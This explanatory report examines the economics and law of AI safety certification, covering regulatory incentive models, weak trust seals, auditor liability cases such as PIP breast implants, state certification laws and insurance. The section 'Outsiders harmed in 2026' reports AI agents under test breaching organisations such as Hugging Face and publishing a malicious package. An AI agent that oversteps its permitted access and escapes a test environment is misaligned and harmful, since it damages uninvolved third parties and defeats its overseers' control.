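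If every finished product had to reach 60, users would benefit. Each firm would add 20 examples, and the provider would not reduce its own effort. The provider would also bear part of the cost, because less profitable firms negotiate lower fees. A minimum below 40 would change nothing. The model therefore weakens the case for certifying the developer first. One audit of the developer reaches many clinics, as the earlier calculation showed, but some of the benefit may go to builders that do less themselves.

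Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, the main concern of most of the American measures, and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. Accident costs fall on the downstream firms, as fines or lost reputation, so harm to a patient or her colleagues counts only if a firm ends up paying for it. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers. An appendix that adds it shows that any kinds of accident that training can't remove may become more common, because safer products are cheaper to supply and firms sell more of them. The model also assumes that all firms are alike and that audits work perfectly, and it has not been fitted to real market data.

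### How a weak minimum can backfire

The simplest model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) has one producer of general-purpose technology and one specialist that adapts it. The two firms first agree on how to split the revenue. The producer then brings the product to some level of safety, which the specialist may raise. Revenue is proportional to the final level, and each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

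With an equal split and no rules, each firm contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. Each firm gets 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly less than the product's current safety level. The producer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 even without help, so it contributes nothing. The specialist does all the work at a cost of 0.240 and receives 0.245, losing nearly all of its earlier profit, while the producer's profit rises to 0.245. Safety falls by 0.01. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this model, there is always some weak minimum that lowers safety, provided that both firms get a share of the revenue.

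Higher minimums on both firms can work much better. If the producer has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, each contributes 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.25, and the product is twice as safe as without rules. A promise alone can't achieve this, because the specialist moves last and would earn more by stopping at 0.75, and the producer, expecting this, would contribute less. Both firms would therefore pay for a way to enforce the bargain. A certificate could do this if their contract required it and the certifier checked how safe the product was, so two firms might have a reason to volunteer for certification together even if no customer asked for it.

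Tsoy finds no such backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' stylised costs and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. How the provider is paid seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider takes a fixed share of revenue, so it can leave work to the specialist without losing income. In Tsoy's model, the provider takes a share of what remains after the firm has paid for its own safety work, so leaving work to the firm lowers the provider's fee. Neither model fits a builder with thirty employees that pays the developer's published price without negotiating. If anything, that builder is closer to the specialist, because the developer's price doesn't fall when the builder's costs rise.

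### A gain that nobody can collect

Neither model gives outsiders a way to pay for their own safety. Suppose that certifying a developer costs \$1.8 million and reduces the expected harm from its AI model by \$4.0 million, which makes certification worthwhile for society. Of that harm, \$1.2 million would have fallen on the deployers, \$0.8 million on the users and \$2.0 million on outsiders, such as the colleagues who catch measles.

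The outsiders buy nothing, so the most that buyers would pay for the improvement is \$2.0 million, the combined gain of deployers and users. If the host, the gateway and the builder each keep a fifth of any extra payment that passes through them, about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) reaches the developer. The developer would receive about \$1.0 million for an improvement that costs it \$1.8 million, so it doesn't make the improvement.

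If the law charged the outsiders' losses to the deployers, the deployers would care about them too:

| \$ million | Outsiders bear their own losses | Deployers pay for outsiders' losses |
|---|---|---|
| What deployers save | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| What users save | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Most that the market can pay | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Developer's half | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Cost of certification | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Developer's profit from certifying | −0.8 | 0.2 |

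The developer now gets certified, and deployers and users share most of the remaining gain with the intermediaries. How courts and insurers might shift losses in this way is a separate question.

Certification can also happen without changing who pays for the harm. The developer would certify in the first case if it received at least 90% of the extra payment, which might be possible if it sold directly to clinics. A purchasing agent representing all the deployers and users could also pay the \$1.8 million and leave them \$0.2 million better off. Both arrangements work only if the buyers themselves gain more than the certificate costs. If outsiders had \$2.5 million at stake and the buyers only \$1.5 million, no arrangement among the buyers alone would pay for the certificate.

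### Who volunteers

The sellers who most want a certificate are not always the best. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Like the certificates in the earlier five-firm example, a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman assessed more than 500,000 popular websites using automated tests from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed, and it installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware. Of the sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

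TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because the sites it certified paid it. Some of its rules repeated what the law or the credit card networks already required. By one count, TRUSTe revoked only two seals in ten years. It did not order a single change in response to 3,416 complaints made since January 2003. Its members included a company whose advertising software installed itself without users' consent.

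TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to change something first. Both accounts could be true. TRUSTe checked privacy practices, and Edelman accepts that a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking the rules. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour, so the sites with the worst practices may have benefited most.

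Edelman found that the seal of BBBOnline, a stricter rival, did better than TRUSTe's and had some positive value, though limited. The lesson therefore applies to lax certification rather than certification in general. He also explains that a worthless seal can survive if the first members are trustworthy and the public learns slowly, because later members can profit from the reputation that the early ones built. TRUSTe's founders were respectable companies that preferred a private scheme to new federal privacy rules, and firms may volunteer for AI schemes for the same reason.

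Among AI developers, Anthropic was an early holder of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and it also had the highest score in Stelling and colleagues' review of safety policies. This fits a pattern in which the first firms to be certified have good practices. If Edelman's argument applies, later certificates may give buyers less assurance than early ones.

### Who keeps the premium

Even when buyers pay extra for a certified product, the premium may not stay with the seller. The best-known evidence comes from Fair Trade coffee, which promises farmers a better price. *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015) used data from an association of coffee cooperatives in Central America and found that the expected benefit to producers was close to zero after counting the coffee that was certified but not sold as Fair Trade.

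This happens because producers can keep joining. Suppose certification costs 3 cents a pound on the whole crop and Fair Trade buyers pay 10 cents a pound extra. A cooperative that sells its whole crop to them gains 7 cents a pound. That gain attracts other cooperatives, while the number of buyers stays the same. Once each cooperative can sell only 30% of its crop as Fair Trade, the average premium across the crop is 3 cents a pound and the gain has disappeared, though the certifier still collects its fees.

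Raluca Dragusanu, Eduardo Montero and Nathan Nunn found larger gains in Costa Rica. Certified mills there got higher prices, especially when the world price was low and Fair Trade's guaranteed minimum mattered more. But the gains within the coffee sector went mainly to farm owners. Unskilled workers, who are poorer, gained little if anything, and intermediaries seem to have lost income.

Something similar could happen to AI developers. The first few to be certified may win contracts from the others, but if all of them are certified, they all pay the certifier and none has an advantage. This would be a failure for Fair Trade, which exists to raise producers' incomes, but not necessarily for AI certification. If developers had to make their assistants safer to get the certificate, patients would still benefit after the premium had gone.

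Making quality easier to compare may also shift profit from the firms that build AI products to the developers whose models they use. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyzes a developer that charges two competing firms for fine-tuning its model and for using the result. In this analysis, policies that make the firms compete harder on quality always help consumers, but they also raise the developer's profits and lower the firms'. A firm that sells an AI tool to clinics has little reason to improve it if the clinics can't judge its quality. A trustworthy certificate could change that, but the firm would then pay the developer for more fine-tuning and might not be able to charge the clinics enough to cover it. The paper covers the quality of AI products in general, so applying it to safety certificates is an inference.

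### Whether users notice

The worked example assumed that users would pay for their own \$0.8 million gain, which they can do only if they notice the certificate and it affects their choices. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues tested this in *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (2025) with 520 people recruited online in Germany. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it an automated adviser should invest.

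Participants were randomly assigned to one of four advisers. Three groups had a software adviser. The first read nothing about how the software had been checked, the second learned that TÜV, a well-known German certifier, had certified it, and the third learned that a mathematical proof had confirmed that it took clients' preferences into account. The fourth group had a human adviser with a professional certificate.

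| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Software certified by TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Software with a proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust and the amount invested did not differ significantly among the three software groups, but people invested significantly more with the human than with the software. Those who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better than those given no information, but they did not trust it significantly more. Whether the imaginary investment then made or lost money affected trust far more than how the adviser had been checked.

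Participants in the experiment risked no real money, and the description of the certificate included a warning that certification did not ensure the software worked correctly, which a seller would be unlikely to put on a label. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed a small one.

Tausch and colleagues summarise earlier studies, whose findings are mixed. One from 2024 found that AI certification labels had no effect on trust, while one on shopping websites found that a seal increased it. Some researchers suggest that labels help only when people start out distrustful. In a 1999 study, customers who saw a seal about a website's business and security practices expected better products, so a label can succeed commercially because people misunderstand it. In a survey, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said certification was very important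 in choosing a financial adviser, which shows how far stated preferences can differ from behaviour.

If patients ignore the certificate, the clinic can't charge them for it, and the market can pay only the deployers' \$1.2 million. Even if the deployers had to pay for the outsiders' losses, certification would save them \$3.2 million. The developer's half would be \$1.6 million, so it would still decline to spend \$1.8 million on certification.

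### The case for certification, and the evidence from AI buyers

A certificate can still reward careful firms if it costs them less to earn than it costs careless ones. Suppose a certificate brings in \$100,000 of extra business. A careful builder already tests its assistant and keeps good records, so it spends \$30,000 to pass. A careless one would have to spend \$150,000 to set up testing from scratch. Only the careful builder applies, and clinics can tell the two apart by the certificate. If the careless builder finds a way to improve enough to pass for \$90,000, the extra business gives it a reason to do so, although no law requires it.

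Certification informs buyers only if careless developers find the audit harder to pass than careful ones do. If someone sells ready-made policies and meeting minutes for \$6,000, both kinds of developer will buy them, and buyers such as clinics will learn nothing. DeepDelver has accused Delve of almost exactly this, which Delve denies. TRUSTe's privacy seal also seems to have been easy for untrustworthy sites to get, while BBBOnline's was somewhat harder to get and more informative.

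Patients don't need to understand the certificate for this to work, because professional buyers can understand it on their behalf. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, which became almost compulsory without any law because large companies made it a condition of buying. They also like the American green-building scheme LEED, which has four levels and lets a building earn one without excelling at everything. A firm at the lowest level still has a commercial reason to aim higher, which a pass/fail certificate doesn't give it. Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels are also graded, but they rank audits rather than developers.

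There is much less evidence that buyers of AI reward safety certificates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten governance schemes and found that only one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, produced a recognised mark with documented value in procurement. They rated ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI certificate, as "none" for sending signals to the market. This low rating is more convincing because they favour certification, so any bias in their own scoring would probably have raised it. Investors may not be able to reward careful firms either. In a survey of venture capital practitioners cited in the paper, only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on responsible AI.

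LiteLLM, a company in the AI supply chain, quickly replaced its security credentials when people began to doubt them, and some of Delve's customers had used theirs to win business. Buyers were evidently asking for credentials, though for information security rather than AI safety, and many apparently accepted the logo without reading the report. This helps careful and careless holders alike to make sales.

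An AI builder could measure the value of its own certificate by showing it at random to some of the clinics that visit its sign-up page and comparing sales. Edelman points out that websites can test their seals this way. Hospital groups buy through tenders, which are too few and too varied for such a test, but a purchasing agent could publish the winning bids with and without a certificate. If certified builders charged more or won more often, that would show who was paying for the certificate. The agent would also need to compare how many urgent messages the certified and uncertified assistants missed, because a higher price alone would be equally consistent with the TRUSTe result, in which certified websites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

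## Who bears the loss when a certificate is wrong

In the earlier example, certifying the developer would have spared outsiders \$2.0 million of harm, but they had no way to pay for the certification. Several real organisations were in a similar position in 2026, when AI agents that developers were testing or training got into the organisations' computers.

### Outsiders harmed in 2026

Hugging Face publicly disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it during a hacking test, according to its August report on the incident.

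Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests with the wrong settings, the earliest in April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's July report. AI agents under test or in development also reached the Australian government's Medicare portal.

None of these organisations had agreed to take part in a test. A clinic can ask a supplier for its certificate, read the scope and buy elsewhere. Hugging Face had no such choice, because it was not buying the agents that attacked it, and it had no say in what OpenAI's outside evaluators examined. The breaches don't prove that Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, announced more than a year earlier, was false. A certifier can confirm that a firm follows its procedures for managing risk without checking whether a model can get out of a test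 environment.

A break-in mostly costs its victims money. Staff have to investigate, replace passwords, rebuild machines and warn customers. Courts are less likely to award compensation for these financial losses than for injuries.

### Whom a certifier owes

An outsider might try to recover its losses from the certifier as well as the developer. Courts have been wary of such claims for almost a century, mostly in cases about accountants.

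In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court considered an audit of Fred Stern, a rubber importer. The accountants certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about \$1 million, although the company was insolvent. They knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders, and supplied 32 copies. Ultramares saw one, lent Stern money and lost it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the accountants owed a duty of care to their client but not to every lender who might read their work. Otherwise, he wrote, a careless slip could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They could still be liable to strangers for fraud, and a jury could infer fraud if an audit was so poor that the accountants had no real basis for their opinion.

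The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a similar view in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had taken over a company whose audited accounts reported a profit of £1.3 million, and later claimed that the company had actually made a loss. The judges held that the auditors had done their work so that existing shareholders could supervise the directors, not so that investors could decide what to buy. English courts took a three-part test from the case: the harm must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough, and imposing a duty must be fair, just and reasonable.

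An AI certifier could also face claims far larger than its fee. Suppose it charges \$60,000 to certify a developer whose model serves 1,000 clinics. If 50 patients a year each claimed \$400,000 from the certifier, the claims would come to \$20 million, more than 300 times its fee. The certifier would have to raise its price enormously or leave the market. But a certifier with no liability to third parties has little to lose from a careless audit except its reputation, and that risk did not prevent Arthur Andersen's audit failures. Brundage and colleagues suggest a middle course in which the law protects people who audit or test models in good faith, provided that they follow established good practice and that the protection leaves no gap in liability.

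Ultramares and Caparo had both lost money on a business decision. English judges have been readier to recognise a duty when somebody is hurt. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a small aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. But in *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords held that a private body that certifies ships owed no such duty to the owners of lost cargo. Its surveyor had let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs, and the ship sank with its cargo. One reason for the ruling was that shipping law already divided such losses between shipowners and cargo owners, who could insure against them.

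By this reasoning, a patient told by the clinic's assistant to ignore her chest pain would have a stronger claim against a careless certifier than Hugging Face would. The emergency department that sees forty people unnecessarily has lost only time and money, so its claim would probably fail.

Tschider (2024) explains in *Will a Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Raise All Boats?* that most American states bar negligence claims over purely financial losses, leaving the victim to rely on a contract. A company attacked by a stranger's AI agents has no such contract. It might have a claim under computer intrusion laws, but those usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack.

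### Breast implants and their certifier

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received its implants before French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. The company collapsed, and its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, went to prison. Many of the women sought compensation from the certifier, which still had money.

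European law required PIP to have its quality system approved by a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a government. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. TÜV made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It did not test the implants or examine the business records, which might have revealed how little approved silicone PIP was buying. Mas later admitted that he had told his staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

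Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012 on medical advice and claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body such as TÜV had to do. In *Schmitt* (February 2017), the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a product might break the rules. The court accepted that the rules were meant to protect patients, but left each country to decide whether patients could claim damages from a certifier. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but in 2020 it accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable under German law.

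French courts disagreed over whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned that judgment in 2015, and the Court of Cassation set aside the appeal ruling in 2018. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €60 million to about 20,000 women. French appeal courts held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

The €60 million came to an interim payment of €3,000 for each woman, and the final amount was to depend on a medical assessment of each claimant. French public health insurance also paid to remove the implants, but it paid for new ones only for women who had needed reconstructive surgery, for example after cancer. Eleven years after inspectors exposed the fraud, courts were still deciding what the certifier owed.

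The *Schmitt* ruling is unfavorable to anyone trying to recover money from an AI certifier. It made the certifier's duty depend mainly on what the scheme required, so a less demanding scheme exposes the certifier to less liability. If a patient were injured, an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier that had interviewed staff and sampled records, as the rules require, could argue that it was never required to test the assistant. The patient would have had no say in those rules, just as Schmitt had none in the rules TÜV followed. The EU later tightened its rules on medical devices, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

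### Certificates as a defence in court

A certificate can also protect the firm that holds it. Connecticut's IVO pilot will let firms use one as evidence in some lawsuits. Legislators first passed the pilot as section 33 of Senate Bill 5, but section 47 of House Bill 5222 has since replaced it with "substantially similar" provisions, according to a Connecticut General Assembly analysis (2026). UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) lists House Bill 5222 as Public Act 26-100.

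Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, how much risk is acceptable and how it will measure the results. Developers may choose whether to take part. An IVO must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change in where or how people use it.

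If a person sues over an injury or property damage caused by an AI model, the court may consider evidence that an IVO verified the model, provided the harm falls within the scope the state approved for that verification. The Act does not specify how much weight the court should give this evidence, and it bars the evidence when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case. A firm also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO about something important, or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

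Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, calls this "evidentiary support" and expects it to attract AI companies to the scheme. The effect may be smaller than Fathom hopes, because a firm accused of negligence can usually try to show that it followed good industry practice, and an independent audit might help it do so even without the Act. The main benefit is probably that the firm no longer has to argue about whether the jury may see the certificate.

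California considered much stronger protection. SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists should keep patients' records. Legislators then replaced its contents with a scheme for certifying AI, and CalMatters reproduces the versions that followed:

| Text | Effect in a suit over injury or property damage | Firms that could use it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, an early draft | Certification is an affirmative defence, which defeats the claim if the firm proves that it was certified | Not limited to developers |
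| SB 813, a later draft | The court presumes that the firm took reasonable care, unless the patient shows otherwise | Developers of AI models and applications |
| SB 813, as enacted in September 2026 | An audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of", the case | Anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI |
| Connecticut's pilot | The court may consider the verification | Not stated, but the model must be a verified one |

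The enacted version could also help patients. The software group BSA objected that the law might lead courts to expect audits that are meant to be voluntary, since a patient's lawyer could ask why the application builder never had one. The law partly addresses this concern, because failure to meet a standard does not by itself create liability. Either way, a patient could use an audit that found a problem as evidence against the firm that ignored it.

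### The case for legal protection

Tschider defends the strongest form of protection, though for information security, not AI safety. She wants the US government to approve existing certificates and give every firm that legitimately holds one a complete defence against claims. Courts find it hard to judge what counts as reasonable security, so they may blame a careful firm because an attack succeeded, and a careless firm may escape liability because the victim cannot find out what it did wrong.

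The current law may also discourage firms from looking for problems. A firm that lists its risks gives a plaintiff evidence that it could foresee the harm, so it may prefer to write less down. Papakonstantinou and colleagues similarly argue that an AI risk a firm documented but did not fix can be more damaging than one it never acknowledged. A complete defence would reverse this incentive, since the firm would need good records to get the certificate. Tschider expects security to improve as certifiers raise their standards, although she accepts that some harm would still occur.

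She considers contracts a poor substitute because their terms depend on bargaining power. She recalls a large organisation that demanded 50 pages of security practices from her client. Two months later, when the client wanted to buy that organisation's services, the organisation refused to accept any security terms. A clinic negotiating with an AI developer can expect similar treatment.

Voluntary schemes also have to give firms a reason to join. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state can add protection from lawsuits to the seal of approval to encourage more companies to apply. If more companies make their assistants safer to get the seal, fewer patients need compensation.

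### What protection would cost patients

An example with invented numbers can help show how many injuries certification would have to prevent to make up for the compensation patients lose. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells ten patients a year to stay at home with chest pain, and each loses \$400,000 in medical costs and wages. Four win in court and recover everything, so the firms pay \$1.6 million and the other six patients together bear \$2.4 million.

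If certification were a complete defence, no patient would recover anything. Patients as a group would then be no worse off only if the number of injuries fell from ten to six, a cut of 40%. Weaker protection needs a smaller improvement:

| Rule | Patients who win, out of every ten injured | Cut in injuries needed to leave patients no worse off |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4 | None |
| The audit is relevant evidence | 3 | 14% |
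| The court presumes reasonable care | 2 | 25% |
| Complete defence | 0 | 40% |

A certificate for the assistant itself, based on thousands of chest-pain messages, might plausibly reduce injuries by that much, while one for keeping an orderly risk register might not reduce them at all. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of either on injuries, so a legislature that grants a complete defence is guessing. Even if injuries fell by 40%, the six patients still injured would get no compensation, leaving each of them worse off than under the old rule.

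A complete defence would also be worth \$1.6 million a year to the firms whether or not the assistant became safer, so they would have a much stronger reason to look for the easiest certificate than any customer gives them now. If Delve's accusers are right, some firms already sought easy certificates when the only reward was extra sales.

Immunity also gives firms no reason to get certified if they would not have paid for the harm anyway. In the earlier example in which outsiders bear their own losses, the developer loses \$0.8 million by getting certified, and immunity from damages it never pays would not change that. When deployers pay for outsiders' losses, the developer already gains \$0.2 million by getting certified, so it doesn't need immunity.

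California's draft presumption covered developers of models and applications, so the clinic could not have used it. The patient's lawyer would therefore have had good reason to concentrate on the clinic, which knows least about the assistant. If the clinic then tried to recover the money from the application builder, their contract might cap the builder's liability.

A certificate could also influence a case to which it does not apply. Suppose the developer's usual model has an IVO's verification, but the gateway sent the patient's message to a substitute. Under Connecticut's rule, the verification should not count, because a different model caused the harm. But unless somebody recorded which model replied, the court may never learn this. The exceptions for reckless or dishonest firms also depend on information the patient may not have. To prove that a firm had misled its IVO, the patient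 would need the firm's internal records, and Tschider notes that plaintiffs often lack the information even for an ordinary negligence claim.

Connecticut's rule is much milder than a complete defence, and it is sensibly limited to a specific harm. If it reduces a patient's chances in court only slightly, a modest improvement in safety would make up for that. However, the statute gives the patient no new claim against an IVO that was wrong. The state may withdraw the IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm verification was meant to prevent and the case exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. Withdrawal might protect later patients, but it would not compensate the one already injured.

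### Insurance

A court award is of little use if the defendant cannot pay it. Suppose the four successful patients sue only the builder, which has thirty employees and \$300,000 in assets. They would get about 19 cents for each dollar awarded. If the builder had a \$5 million liability policy that covered the assistant, they would be paid in full.

Many ordinary liability policies may no longer cover losses from generative AI. Bauer (2026) notes in *Insuring the Fallback* that standard liability forms began to carry exclusions for it in January 2026. Specialised AI policies appeared in the same period, some with limits in the tens of millions per insured organisation. A builder could renew its usual policy without noticing that it no longer covered its main product. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require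 frontier companies that sell to the public sector to carry explicit AI cover.

AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate for agents, wants to link an agent's audit to its insurance. The tests indicate how often the agent is likely to fail, which helps an insurer set the premium, and the policy covers losses if the agent does fail. An insurer that passes a dangerous agent loses its own money, as it would under the compulsory insurance that the Institute for Law & AI prefers. The company that runs the tests has less incentive to be careful if it only earns a commission and other insurers bear the losses.

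Bauer's model gives a reason to doubt that insurers will check as much as they should. In the model, professional firms such as radiology practices use AI but keep staff who can catch its mistakes. Clients can't judge the staff from the reports, because the AI writes as fluently as an expert. A practice can instead promise to pay a fixed sum if an AI mistake gets past its staff and the client can prove it. Practices with alert staff expect to pay less often, so the promise costs them less than careless ones, which makes it evidence of alert staff.

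If the practice insures most of the promise with a company that never inspects it, the insurer charges alert and careless practices the same premium. The insured part then costs both the same and no longer distinguishes them. Bauer calculates how much of the promise can still do so:

W + (1 + λ) × q × K

Here W is the practice's own capital, K is the most the insurer can pay, λ is the insurer's mark-up, and q is the probability that its audit reveals how good the staff are. Suppose the practice has \$1 million, the insurer can pay \$10 million and the mark-up is 20%. Without an audit, the informative part is only \$1 million, and it would be the same if the insurer could pay \$100 million. It rises to \$7 million if the audit works half the time and to \$13 million if it always works.

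Clients benefit when the insurer inspects, because they can then tell good practices from bad ones. But the insurer earns nothing from that benefit, so it has reason to inspect less than would be best for everyone. Inspection can also make the promise unnecessary, because clients can judge the practice for themselves if the results leak out, for example in tender documents.

The model has only two types of practice, uses invented figures and does not cover AI developers. But it fits the clinic fairly well, because the clinic relies on a nurse to catch the assistant's mistakes. If the clinic's insurer never asks whether she still reads the replies, a large policy is no evidence that she does. The benefits in the model are also proportional to the chance that a client can prove a mistake, which is another reason for the clinic to record which AI model wrote each reply.

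Legal protection for certified firms can also stop liability insurance from compensating victims. A liability insurer pays what its customer owes. If a certificate gave the builder a complete defence, the builder would owe nothing, so the insurer would pay nothing, and the patient would receive no money from either despite the builder's \$5 million policy. A state that wants certificates to bring insurance money to victims therefore has to leave certified firms liable for at least some of the harm.

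The terms of the insurance policy matter too. PIP had a liability insurer, but the policy covered only harm that occurred in France. A German patient challenged this limit, and in 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to the limit. Similarly, a policy that covered only the clinic's assistant would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it were not a product that a customer was using. To compensate such victims, a developer's policy would also have to cover testing and training.

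Car insurance is a better model for protecting strangers. British drivers must be insured for injuries to other people, and an injured pedestrian can be compensated without having a contract with the driver. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. An equivalent for AI would require every developer above a certain size to carry insurance, and would compensate outsiders for financial losses as well as injuries.

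Ordinary insurance could not cover the worst cases. A policy with a \$50 million limit would pay only 0.5% of the losses from a \$10 billion disaster. American nuclear operators face the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act requires them to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's policy covers. If the six companies that signed the White House Accord had to share losses this way, each would have a financial reason to want the other five properly audited.
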